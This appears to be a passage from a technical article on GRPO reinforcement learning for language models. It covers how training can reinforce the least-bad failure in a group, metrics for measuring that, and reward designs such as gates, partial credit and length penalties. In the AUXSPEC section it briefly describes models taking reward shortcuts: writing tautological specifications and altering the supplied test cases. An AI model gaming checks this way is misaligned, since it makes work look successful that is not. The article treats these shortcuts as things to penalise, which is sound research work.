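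Even with this guarantee, training can take a long time. Mei and colleagues simulated a choice among 20 actions with very noisy rewards, where the best action was worth about 0.97 and the runner-up about 0.95. The runner-up started with a probability of 88%, and the policy stayed near a reward of 0.95 for about 8 million steps before improving. Their proof also uses the exact expected reward, whereas a group of four gives only an estimate, and they leave open what happens in that case.

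Both papers mainly study *natural* policy gradient, which divides each update by the action's probability and so takes very large steps on rare actions. Language-model training normally doesn't do this, so the papers' failure rates don't directly apply to it. For ordinary policy gradient with two actions, Chung and colleagues proved that the policy eventually reaches the better action, but they still saw runs linger near the worse one when the baseline was negative.

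The three-answer example shows why the baseline matters even for ordinary gradients. The good answer's logit gets an average push of +0.0008 with either baseline. With a baseline of 0.1807, more than 99% of that push comes from the one sample in 1,000 that is the good answer. With a baseline of 0.5, about 39% of it comes from penalties on the two poor answers, which make up nearly all samples. Until a run samples the good answer, the 0.5 baseline gives it a small, steady push toward that answer, while the 0.1807 baseline gives it almost none.

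Such runs are common. Forty steps with groups of four produce 160 samples, and a response with a probability of 0.1% would be missing from all of them about 85% of the time. Within those forty steps, exact gradient ascent would have raised the probability of the less-bad answer above 90%.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. After reinforcement learning, a model may solve more problems on its first attempt but fewer within 256 attempts. If correct answers have a total probability of $w$, the probability that a group of $G$ samples contains none of them is $(1-w)^G$. For groups of eight, that is 98.4% when $w$ is 0.002 and 43% when $w$ is 0.1. Exact reward maximization would make the correct answers more likely, but a real run can lose them before it samples them often enough.

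Zhou's rewards are binary, so a group in which every answer is wrong has no direct effect. The damage comes from updates on other prompts, which make the model more certain on all prompts. Graded rewards would also push the model directly toward the least-bad wrong answer, so they should carry at least as much risk of early commitment. Zhou's remedy was to keep the model close to its original distribution on prompts where the original model failed all eight attempts. Across three training runs, this improved both first-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved within many attempts.

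### Learning from failures alone

If positive advantages cause early commitment, a developer could try training without them. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset and scored each answer +1 if correct and −1 if incorrect. One run trained only on the correct answers and another only on the incorrect ones.

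They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. High values at large $k$ show that the model still produces varied solutions.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
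| Incorrect answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

Training with penalties alone achieved almost all of GRPO's gain on the first attempt and avoided GRPO's small loss at 256 attempts. Training on correct answers alone lowered the score at 256 attempts by 5.7 points. The MATH figures are better evidence than the AIME ones, because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions and GRPO and penalties alone differ by a single question.

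Zhu and colleagues' explanation matches the three-answer table. Penalising a token raises the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the model's next most likely tokens gain the most. Reinforcing a token lowers every alternative, including good ones. Entropy stayed close to its original level in the model trained on penalties but dropped quickly in the model trained on correct answers. A version that kept the positive updates at a tenth of their strength did better still on the first attempt, scoring 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256 on MATH.

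The experiment shows that a model can learn from a group in which no sample gets a positive advantage. It doesn't show that reinforcing failures is harmful, because the positive updates that Zhu and colleagues removed were for correct answers.

Penalties also work less well on other models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three. On the mathematics model, penalties alone raised the reward, but by less than training on both correct and incorrect answers. On a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, penalties alone damaged its reasoning. On a general base model, the reward fluctuated without rising steadily, and the model eventually wrote garbled text. Tang and colleagues argue that penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens, and that some of it ends up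 on irrelevant ones. Penalties therefore help only when the model's alternatives are good.

Later papers disagree about what positive and negative updates do. *EAPO* (2026) compared them on open-ended questions, which resemble research proposals more than mathematics problems do. Training on negative samples alone kept entropy higher and raised rewards faster than training on positive samples alone. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) argues instead that positive updates sustain the useful variety in successful reasoning, while negative updates remove the noise in failed attempts.

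Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied GRPO training with both positive and negative updates. At several points, they tested whether each kind moved the model toward its final responses. The positive updates did, while the negative ones mostly moved it away from them. This fits the view that penalties delay the model's commitment and the positive updates determine what it commits to. If so, it matters a great deal whether the positive updates reinforce good responses or the least bad of a poor group.

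### Which complaints survive

GRPO mostly pursues the right objective, even when it reinforces the least-bad sample in a poor group. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the objective, and an exact method would also climb from a reward of 2 to a 4 before it reached a 9. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective, because it rescales each group by a number that depends on the group's rewards, and the proof that subtracting the mean is safe doesn't cover this step.

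Changing the baseline can't fix a reward that is itself wrong. Suppose a proposal must score at least 6 to be acceptable. One model always writes proposals that score 5, and another writes ones that score 1 half the time and 8 the other half. A laboratory that can only use acceptable proposals would want the second model, because half of its proposals reach the bar and none of the first model's do. But the first model has the higher average score, 5 against 4.5, so any algorithm that maximises the average would favour it, including PPO with a perfect critic.

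Committing too early to poor responses is a fault of training with few samples. Giving a positive advantage to a response that scores 4 makes the model more likely to write others like it and less likely to write one that scores 9, which would have shown how poor the first was. The evidence for this is strongest in small bandit problems, and in language models it comes mainly from experiments with binary rewards.

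Noise is a separate problem, and it is worst in poor groups. If four proposals are equally bad and the expert's scores differ by chance, GRPO still reinforces one of them. Such errors cancel on average, but each one changes the model. With noisy rewards, the guarantee that Mei and colleagues proved requires a step size that shrinks as an action's true reward gets closer to the policy's expected reward. Scores in a poor group are often close together, so safe steps would be small. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the steps larger instead, as in the near-tie.

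The remaining objection is that training can stall below an acceptable score. Once a model reliably writes proposals that score 4, every proposal in a group has an advantage of zero, so the scores provide no training signal. A fixed baseline of 6 would give each of those proposals an advantage of −2 and push the model away from them, but not necessarily toward anything better. In the three-answer example, a penalty on the less-bad answer raises the bad answer's logit 600 times as much as the good one's, because the bad answer is 600 times as likely.

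## How to measure the effect in a training run

To count how often a run reinforces failures, a developer needs each response's reward, its advantage and the prompt it answered, all of which GRPO already produces. The developer also has to choose the reward below which a response counts as a failure, because GRPO doesn't use such a threshold.

### Setting the bar

The developer should decide before training starts which answers count as good enough, because the results can depend heavily on that choice. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two models to write computer programs and formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. Their evaluation accepted programs that gave correct answers but ran slowly. By that standard, the smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, solved 77.1% of the programming problems on its first attempt. Counting slow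 programs as failures lowers the figure to 44.7%.

For the research proposals, the bar is the expert's 6. For code with unit tests, it might be passing every test. Setting a bar is harder with a reward model trained on pairs of responses, because its scores have no absolute meaning. The developer can instead have people label a random sample of responses as acceptable or not, and use those labels.

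### Sorting the groups

Once there is a bar, every group in the log falls into one of four kinds.

| Kind of group | Rewards | Example | Failures that GRPO reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | All equal | 4, 4, 4, 4 | None |
| All above the bar | Unequal, all 6 or more | 7, 7, 8, 9 | None |
| Mixed | Some below 6, some not | 2, 2, 3, 9 | None here, but possible |
| Poor with spread | Unequal, all below 6 | 2, 2, 3, 4 | At least one |

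Silent groups should be removed first, since they can fall on either side of the bar. It's worth recording which side, because four scores of 9 suggest the model has already mastered the prompt, while four scores of 2 suggest the prompt is too hard for it.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the *Advantage Collapse Rate* as the share of groups in a batch whose learning signal is negligible. It can be used to track silent groups and requires no extra computation, because GRPO already computes the spread of rewards in each group. But a group with nearly tied rewards, such as 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, still produces a large update, so it should be counted as silent only if the training run discards it.

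### Two numbers to log

Counting poor groups isn't enough, because a mixed group can reinforce a failure too, as with the 5 in a group of 2, 2, 5 and 9. The developer should count individual responses as well. If $B$ is the bar and $N$ is the number of responses in a batch, two useful numbers are

$$F = \frac{\#\{i : r_i < B \text{ and } A_i > 0\}}{N}, \qquad W = \frac{\sum_{i:\,r_i < B} \max(A_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(A_i, 0)}.$$

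$F$ is the share of responses that fall below the bar but have a positive advantage. $W$ is the share of the total positive advantage that goes to those responses.

The poor, good and mixed groups contain 12 proposals in total. Only the 3 and the 4 in the poor group are failures with a positive advantage, so $F$ is 2 in 12, or 17%. Their advantages add up to 1.81, out of 5.33 for all proposals with positive advantages, so $W$ is 34%.

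The developer should compute $W$ from the advantages that the run actually applies. If the run did not divide by the standard deviation, the same two proposals would account for only 1.5 of the 8 points of positive advantage, or 19%. If the run gives every token equal weight, the developer should also multiply each advantage by the length of the response. If the run discards some groups, the developer should compute both numbers from only the remaining responses and report how many groups the run discarded.

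Common training metrics can't replace these two numbers. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, lists the average reward and the average spread within groups. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, for a tool that trains diffusion models (the kind that generate images), includes the average spread and the share of silent groups. It treats a falling spread as an early warning that rewards are saturating. None of these metrics takes account of the bar, so two very different batches can look the same:

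| Groups in the batch | Average reward | Average spread | Silent groups | $F$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 4 and 7, 7, 8, 9 | 5.25 | 0.83 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 4, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 5, 6, 7 | 5.25 | 0.83 | 0 | 12.5% | 8% |

### Tracking by stage and difficulty

A single figure for a whole run can hide the effect, because poor groups are most common early in training and on hard prompts, and many easy prompts will dilute them. The developer should therefore compute $F$ and $W$ separately for each stage of training and level of difficulty. A simple measure of difficulty is how often the model reached the bar on a prompt before training began. This keeps each prompt in the same category throughout, whereas a measure based on the current model would move prompts between categories as the model improved.

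A chart of the average reward should also show the share of responses that reach the bar. If a model's proposals on hard prompts improve from 2s to 4s, the average reward doubles but none of them becomes acceptable. If this pattern continues for many steps while $W$ stays high, training is probably teaching the model to write better failing proposals without bringing it closer to writing a good one.

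A scatter plot of each group's average reward against the spread of its rewards shows all the groups at once. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained agents to operate phone apps, plotted this before and after training. Before training, the groups covered a wide range of both. Afterwards many had little spread, especially those with an average reward close to the maximum. To find poor groups on such a plot, a developer could colour each point by whether the group's best response reached the bar. The average alone isn't enough to identify them, because the mixed group averages 4, which is below the bar, even though one of its responses scored 9.

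### How often GRPO reinforced failures in one batch

Garg and colleagues trained a model to rate two candidate answers to the same question, with a reward that depended on how much higher it rated the correct answer than the incorrect one. In an early GRPO batch of 64 prompts with 8 responses each, they found that 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

In one example, the model rated a wrong program above a correct one and received a reward of −1. The group's average reward was −1.125, so this response had an advantage of +0.125 before any division, and GRPO made the mistaken judgement more likely.

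The 18% comes from a single batch early in training, when failures are most common, so it is not an estimate for a whole run. The run also discarded silent groups. If Garg and colleagues calculated the 18% after discarding them, the share among all generated responses would be lower.

### Separating bad luck from a low average

Some failures have a positive advantage only because the rest of their group happened to be unusually bad. Suppose the model's proposals on the harder prompt score 3.4 on average in the long run, while the poor group's mean is 2.75. The proposal that scored 3 beats the group's mean but not the long-run average, so its positive advantage is a sampling error. The proposal that scored 4 beats both, so even exact reward maximization would favour it.

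Garg and colleagues sampled 128 responses for each of 80 tasks to see how often groups of 8 underestimate the true average. An average of 128 responses is four times as precise as an average of 8, so it can stand in for the true average. They report that GRPO overestimated advantages on tasks of all difficulties. The check took 10,240 responses, equal to 20 of their training batches, which is practical only when a program scores the responses rather than a human expert.

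Anyone repeating the check should include the silent groups, in which every sample gets the same reward. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group mean is right on average over all groups, but not once the silent ones are removed. With binary rewards, it is then too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones.

For example, if a model solves a problem 10% of the time, every response fails in about 43% of groups of 8, and those groups provide no learning signal. The remaining groups each contain at least one success, so each has a mean of at least 12.5%, and these means average 17.6%. GRPO therefore underestimates the advantage of every response in those groups, including the correct ones. Yang and colleagues prove that discarding groups with little spread can also bias the mean when rewards are graded, but the direction of that bias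 usually depends on how the rewards are distributed.

### Replaying a run with different rewards

A developer can also use stored responses to test a change in the reward without generating new ones. In this method, called *replay*, the developer changes the reward for one type of response, then recalculates the mean and the advantages in every group that contains it.

Wang and colleagues used replay to choose the rewards in *AUXSPEC*. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and put each one through a series of checks. A response that passed them all usually scored 1, and any other got a score set by the first check it failed:

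| First check failed | Reward |
|---|---|
| The response has the required format | 0 |
| The code compiles | 0.1 |
| The given test cases are unchanged | 0.1 |
| The tests pass | 0.2 |
| The specification is not a tautology | 0.1 |
| A judge approves the overall quality | 0.4 |

A tautological specification describes how to compute the answer instead of stating what makes an answer correct. Wang and colleagues considered this a shortcut and wanted training to discourage it even in groups where every response failed. When tautological specifications received a reward of 0.1, their average advantage was negative in every group. In a replay with a reward of 0.3, their advantage became positive in groups where no response earned the full score.

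Another shortcut was to alter the test cases that came with the problem. Wang and colleagues examined this in repair tasks, in which the model had to fix a faulty specification. They gave the shortcut a reward of 0.1, and 0.8% of the responses that took it had a positive advantage. In a replay with a reward of 0.2, 58.3% did. This is probably because code that doesn't compile, the most common failure, also scores 0.1, so 0.2 would often be above the group's mean.

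The same calculation works on the poor group. Suppose the proposal that scored 4 is vague, and the developer wants to know what would happen if the expert gave vague proposals a 2. The scores become 2, 2, 3 and 2, and the vague proposal's advantage falls from +1.51 to −0.58. The advantage of the proposal that scored 3 rises from +0.30 to +1.73. The change stops GRPO from reinforcing vagueness, but GRPO now reinforces a different failure more strongly.

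A replay is exact only for a single update. If the reward for tautologies had been 0.3, the model would probably have learned to write more of them, and later groups would have differed from the stored ones.

### Why a high count doesn't prove harm

*AUXSPEC* also shows that a model can improve greatly while GRPO-style updates reinforce many failures. No response was fully successful in 37% of the specification-writing groups in the run with the larger, 27-billion-parameter model, and in 47% of those in the run with the smaller model. Rewards still differed within most of these groups. If success means a full score, poor groups with spread made up about 32% of all specification groups for the larger model and 40% for the smaller one, and each reinforced at least one failure.

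Yet the larger model's first-attempt success rate at writing specifications rose from 18.7% to 65.7%, and the smaller model's rose from 10.1% to 58.6%. As rewards rose, so did the share of fully successful responses across all tasks, from 18.4% in the first 40 steps to 45.0% in the last 40 for the larger model, and from 9.9% to 38.5% for the smaller one.

The slow programs give a closer view of how this can happen. They scored 0.5, so they had a positive advantage only when fewer than two of the 16 responses in the group earned the full score. For the larger model, this changed as training went on:

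| Larger model, programming tasks | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with no fully successful response | 44% | 0% |
| Average advantage of slow programs | +0.10 | −0.17 |

Slow programs made up 14.5% of the larger model's correct programs in the first 20 steps and 67.4% in steps 81 to 100, but 0.4% at the end. Training reinforced slow programs while they were the best programs the model could write, then discouraged them once the model could write fast ones.

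The smaller model made less progress. About 72% of its slow programs were in groups without a fast correct one, compared with 48% for the larger model, so they kept their positive advantage for longer. At the end of training, 30.4% of its correct programs were still slow. This looks like the stall that critics of GRPO worry about, but the comparison isn't clean because the models differed in size and the smaller one did not practice speeding up its own slow programs during training.

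Counts like these show which responses training reinforced, but not whether reinforcing them harmed the final model. To test that, a developer would need a second run with the same starting model, prompts and amount of training, in which failures never get a positive advantage. The developer could then compare how often each final model reaches the bar on the first attempt, and how often it does so at least once in many attempts.

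### Runs in which most scores are high

In some runs, the bigger problem is that nearly every response scores well. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for scoring the answers. A smaller model, which didn't change during training, applied the rubrics and gave scores up to 1.

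In one sample of 32,653 groups of 8 responses, 24.5% of the groups were silent. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the silent groups, and every response scored 0.2 or less in only 2.2% of them, so uniformly low groups made up about 0.5% of the total. Among all groups, 75.4% had no score below 0.8. If a score below 0.8 counts as a failure, GRPO could have reinforced a failure in at most a quarter of the groups.

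But nobody had checked the 0.8 threshold against an outside standard, and the judge was weak. On RewardBench2, a test of telling better responses from worse ones, Chen and colleagues report an average score of 49.2 when this judge applied the rubrics and 65.7 when the much stronger GPT-5.4 did. Some of the high-scoring groups may therefore have contained poor responses that the judge missed.

Their method for investigating silent groups is useful more widely. It measures how much the responses in a group differ in wording and in meaning. If the responses are nearly identical, equal scores are expected. If they differ a lot but get equal scores, the rubric is probably missing differences that matter.

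A response can also get a high total score and a positive advantage when it and every other response in its group miss something essential, such as a warning about a dangerous drug interaction. *RuACT* (2026) looked at individual rubric criteria while training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. In 25.2% of cases no response in the group met the criterion, and in another 35.7% every response did. Either way, the criterion adds the same amount to every response's reward, so it has no effect on which responses GRPO reinforces. About 75% of groups had at least one criterion of each kind. Developers who use rubrics should therefore also log, for each criterion, how often no response in a group meets it.

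## Designing the reward so that failures do not compete

GRPO can reinforce the best sample in a poor group only because the failures have different rewards. A developer can remove those differences before GRPO computes advantages, but the most obvious way to punish failure leaves them in place.

### A penalty that every failure shares

Suppose the developer subtracts 10 points from every proposal below the bar. The poor group's scores of 2, 2, 3 and 4 become −8, −8, −7 and −6. The mean also falls by 10, from 2.75 to −7.25, and the standard deviation stays at 0.83. The advantages are still −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51, and a penalty of 1,000 points wouldn't change them either.

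The same penalty does work when some proposals pass. In the group of 2, 2, 5 and 9, the failing proposal that scored 5 had an advantage of +0.17 without the penalty. With the penalty, the scores are −8, −8, −5 and 9, the mean is −3, and that proposal's advantage falls to −0.28. A developer who tested the penalty only on groups like this one would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

Penalising one kind of failure more than the others can stop it from scoring highest in a poor group, but then another kind of failure scores highest instead, as happened in the replay with the vague proposal.

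### Ranking every pass above every failure

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, used a more careful reward to train agents that fix bugs in software repositories. The repository's tests decide whether an attempt passes. A model also writes a rubric for each bug, covering which files and functions the agent should change, what kind of edit it should make and how many steps it should need. A second model scores the finished attempt against this rubric, giving a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

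$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \tfrac12 < \gamma < 1.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, failures earn between 0 and 0.1 and passes between 0.9 and 1, so the rubric seems able to make only a small difference among failures. The table applies this reward to the research proposals, using a tenth of the expert's score as $s$.

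| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | −0.90, −0.90, +0.30, +1.51 |
| Mixed | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.99 | −0.59, −0.59, −0.56, +1.73 |

In the mixed group, the factor of 0.1 keeps the three failures' rewards close together, so they get almost the same advantage. In the poor group, every reward is multiplied by 0.1, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. GRPO then gives the failures the same advantages as if the rubric score were the whole reward.

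Even in a mixed group, a failure that ranks below every pass can have a positive advantage. For example, with $\gamma = 0.6$, a group of four might contain one failure with a perfect rubric score, and two failures and a pass with rubric scores of 0. The rewards are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.6, so the first failure is above the mean of 0.25. To rule this out for groups of size $G$, $\gamma$ must be at least $1 - 1/G$, which is 0.75 for groups of four and about 0.94 for groups of 16.

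Han and colleagues wanted the rubric to rank failures, so that an agent could learn from an attempt that nearly succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, their 4-billion-parameter model resolved 38.9%, compared with 36.2% when it was rewarded only for passing the tests. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 63.5% and 61.1%. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. But the rubric ranked the successful attempts too, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of ranking failures from that of ranking successes. The reward as a whole helped, so ranking the failures probably didn't do great damage.

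### Giving every failure the same reward

A developer who doesn't want failures to compete can give them all one score. With a bar of $B$, the simplest such *gate* is

$$r' = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } r \ge B \\ 0 & \text{if } r < B. \end{cases}$$

The poor group's rewards become 0, 0, 0, 0, so its advantages are all zero. The mixed group's rewards become 0, 0, 0, 9, with advantages of −0.58 for each failure and +1.73 for the 9. The good group's rewards don't change, so GRPO still discourages its two acceptable 7s.

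No failure can get a positive advantage under this rule, whatever the size of the group, because all the failures share the group's lowest reward and the mean can't be below it. Any shared score below the bar would have this effect, but the choice of score affects which passing proposals are reinforced. If the expert gives 2, 6, 9 and 10, replacing the failing 2 with 0 puts the mean at 6.25, so GRPO discourages the acceptable 6. Replacing it with −10 puts the mean at 3.75, so GRPO reinforces the 6. A large penalty is therefore useful once all failures get the same score.

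The gate makes the model more sensitive to grading mistakes near the bar. Suppose four proposals deserve 2, 4, 5 and 5, but the expert gives one of the 5s a 6. Without the gate, this raises that proposal's advantage from +0.82 to +1.18. With the gate, its advantage rises from 0 to +1.73, the largest possible in a group of four, even though the proposal should have failed.

The gate's larger drawback is that the model can no longer learn from the difference between a bad proposal and a nearly good one. If only one proposal in 1,000 is good enough, as in the earlier three-part example, about 99.6% of groups of four would give no training signal, even when they contain partial successes.

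One response is to spend more computation on those prompts. In *EFRame*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on geometry problems with binary rewards, sampling five answers to each. If all five were wrong, they sampled another 20 at a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random. They trained only on the correct answers from this second round, and kept samples with large advantages to reuse later. Accuracy on Geometry3K reached 55.2%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO and 38.4% before training, and each step took 35% longer.

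Extra sampling helps most when success is uncommon but not extremely rare. If 2% of answers are correct, going from five samples to 25 raises the chance of getting at least one correct answer from about 10% to 40%, ignoring any effect of temperature. If only 0.1% are correct, the chance with 25 samples is just 2.5%. For prompts that hard, the developer has to decide whether to reward failures that come close.

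### When partial credit helps and when it impedes

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed this choice mathematically in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* and then tested it. They consider a best answer, a mediocre one and several bad ones, with no features in common. As in the three-answer example, exact gradient ascent can first give nearly all the probability to the mediocre answer if it starts out common.

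One analysis compares training on the true reward with training on a deliberately wrong reward that gives the mediocre answer the lowest score. Let $p$ be the best answer's starting probability. With the true reward, $p$ falls until the policy almost always gives the mediocre answer, and escaping takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$. With the wrong reward, the policy comes close to the best answer in time at most on the order of $p^{-1}$. The difference between these times grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

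Those exponents are close together, so the proof guarantees only a slowly growing ratio, but the actual reduction in training steps can be large. In the three-answer example, lowering the less-bad answer's reward from 0.3 to 0.1, to match the bad answer's, makes the good answer the most likely in about 750 steps instead of roughly 17,000.

The theory also covers answers that share features. If the mediocre and best answers have features in common, learning the mediocre one doesn't necessarily hinder learning the best one. If their features conflict, the delay is longer, and the policy may never reach the best answer. The theorem describes the case where learning a nearly good answer doesn't lead to the best one, so it doesn't show that partial credit is bad in general.

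Shang and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and 4,000 general prompts. They added the same two constraints to every prompt in a dataset, such as a rule that the response must start with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. They trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 responses per prompt.

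When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. In that setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught it both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the model initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, showed the same pattern.

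GRPO's division probably adds to the effect. Suppose that half of all responses satisfy the easy constraint and 2% satisfy the hard one, independently. In a very large group, the advantages would be:

| Constraints satisfied | Share of responses | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49% | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Only the easy one | 49% | +0.92 | −0.10 |
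| Only the hard one | 1% | +0.92 | −0.10 |
| Both | 1% | +2.85 | +9.95 |

With partial credit, about 92% of the positive advantage goes to responses that satisfy only the easy constraint. All-or-nothing scoring gives all of it to complete successes, but only if the group contains one. At these rates, 38% of groups of 96 responses would contain no complete success. If complete successes were ten times rarer, that share would rise to 91%, which makes it more plausible that a run could fail by bad luck.

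Shang and colleagues chose constraint pairs to illustrate each kind of behaviour, so their results don't show how often partial credit causes trouble. They also found that for some pairs with very unequal starting rates, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, sometimes when the all-or-nothing reward failed. A developer therefore can't choose between the two rewards from starting rates alone.

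Training can also start with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing scoring later. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this worked better than all-or-nothing scoring from the start for a model that almost never succeeded at first. A reasonable time to switch is when more than half of groups contain at least one success. If samples are independent, this happens once the success rate passes about 16% for groups of four, or 4% for groups of 16.

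### Length and format

A gate fails if the developer then adds another graded term to the reward, such as a bonus of 0.1 for staying under two pages. If only one proposal in the poor group is that short, its advantage is +1.73. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help, as with the household-task agents' prediction reward.

Wang and colleagues use binary rewards in EFRame wherever possible because, when all the answers to a problem are wrong, terms for length or format decide the advantages. A wrong answer can then be reinforced merely for being short. When all the answers are right, the same terms can penalize a correct answer for being long.

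*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies length penalties, which developers add because reasoning models often write thousands of tokens for easy problems. With these penalties, responses sometimes shrink until the model can no longer reason, and accuracy collapses. The paper attributes the collapse to penalizing the length of wrong answers.

Their proof considers two wrong answers of lengths $\ell_1 < \ell_2$, each with a reward of $-\beta\ell_i$. The mean is halfway between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is half the distance between them. The shorter answer's advantage is therefore

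$$A_1 = \frac{\beta(\ell_2 - \ell_1)/2}{\beta(\ell_2 - \ell_1)/2} = 1,$$

and the longer answer's is −1. Both the size of the penalty and the difference in length cancel. Wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens get the same advantages as wrong answers of 1,000 and 8,000.

Lee and colleagues also claim that the advantage grows to infinity as the lengths converge, which contradicts this result. Their proof lets the standard deviation of the lengths shrink to zero while the gap between the lengths stays fixed. With two answers, the standard deviation is half the gap, so both shrink together and the size of each advantage stays at 1. In their experiments, with groups of 16, the square-root limit keeps every advantage at or below 3.87. The problem is that the advantages don't shrink when the difference in length becomes trivial.

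Even a tiny length penalty can therefore matter. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01, with length measured as a fraction of the maximum. In a group where 70% of answers are correct, the longest and shortest wrong answers differ in advantage by at most about 0.02. In a group where all the answers are wrong, they differ by at least 2. For a problem the model solves 20% of the time, only about 2.8% of groups of 16 are all wrong, but in each of those groups the difference in advantage due to length is about 90 times as large.

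The experiments are less clear than the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on math problems for 1,200 steps and tested the model on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Their reward included a bonus for short correct answers and a separate length term, weighted by $\beta$, for wrong ones.

| Run | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| $\beta = 0$, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
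| $\beta = 0$, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 65.8% | 901 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 61.8% | 991 |
| $\beta = 0.10$ | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Every run with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without it. As printed, the term is $-\beta(1 - \ell/L)$, where $L$ is the maximum length, so longer wrong answers get a higher reward. If the runs used that formula, the term can't have directly taught the model to write shorter wrong answers.

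Another run subtracted a plain length penalty from every answer, right or wrong, and ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens, as the theory predicts. A separate run gave every wrong answer a score of −1, whatever its length, and rewarded only correct answers for being short, so the pressure to shorten must have come from the correct answers. That run ended at 55.8% accuracy.

The same arithmetic could cause this. When every answer in a group is correct, the bonus for being short is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO scales it up to full strength. Removing the length term from wrong answers eliminates the learning signal from all-wrong groups but doesn't change how all-correct groups are scored.

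Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct answers and adjusts the bonus during training. It compares each answer's length with a moving average for recent correct answers rather than a fixed maximum, and it lowers the bonus's weight when accuracy drops by two percentage points or more. On MATH-500, training cut length by 62%, to 2,134 tokens, and accuracy stayed about the same, at 88.4%. On the harder OlympiadBench, length fell by 46% and accuracy stayed at 55.3%.

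These are good results, but they come from a single run of a method whose simpler version collapsed in one of two runs. Lowering the bonus's weight can protect accuracy only in mixed groups, because the weight cancels in an all-correct group. ACOER also keeps a separate point for using the required format, even for wrong answers, so a group of wrong answers gives no training signal only if all of them pass the format check or all fail it.

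The safest approach for a developer who wants to save tokens is to apply secondary reward terms only to responses that pass. If every response in a group fails, they all get zero advantage, whatever the secondary terms measure. Length still needs monitoring in groups where every response passes.

### Normalizing each component separately

Another approach is to normalize each component of the reward separately, as GDPO (Liu et al., 2026) does, and then add the resulting advantages. This keeps a component with a large spread from dominating one with a small spread.

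Normalizing each reward component separately doesn't by itself help a poor group. Suppose the reward for the research proposals has two components, a pass/fail result and the expert's score. In the poor group, the pass/fail results are all 0 and contribute nothing. The expert's scores are still 2, 2, 3 and 4, and normalizing them gives the best failure the same advantage as before, +1.51. In a mixed group, separate normalization can even strengthen a minor component, because it gives a tiny length bonus the same spread of advantages as the pass/fail result.

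*PAPO* avoids this by normalizing the second component only among responses that pass. It was designed for mathematics, where a program checks the final answer and a judge model scores the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. The total advantage is the sum of two parts:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{answer}} + A_i^{\text{reasoning}}.$$

The first part of the advantage applies GRPO's usual formula to the pass/fail results of the whole group. The second part applies the same formula to the reasoning scores of the correct answers. It is zero for wrong answers, and for all answers when fewer than two are correct.

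For proposals that score 2, 2, 7 and 9, the first part gives −1, −1, +1 and +1. The second part subtracts 1 from the 7's total and adds 1 to the 9's, so the totals are −1, −1, 0 and +2. The failures no longer compete, but the acceptable 7 gets no reinforcement, and in some groups a passing response gets a negative total. The method allows this so that training keeps improving the reasoning behind correct answers.

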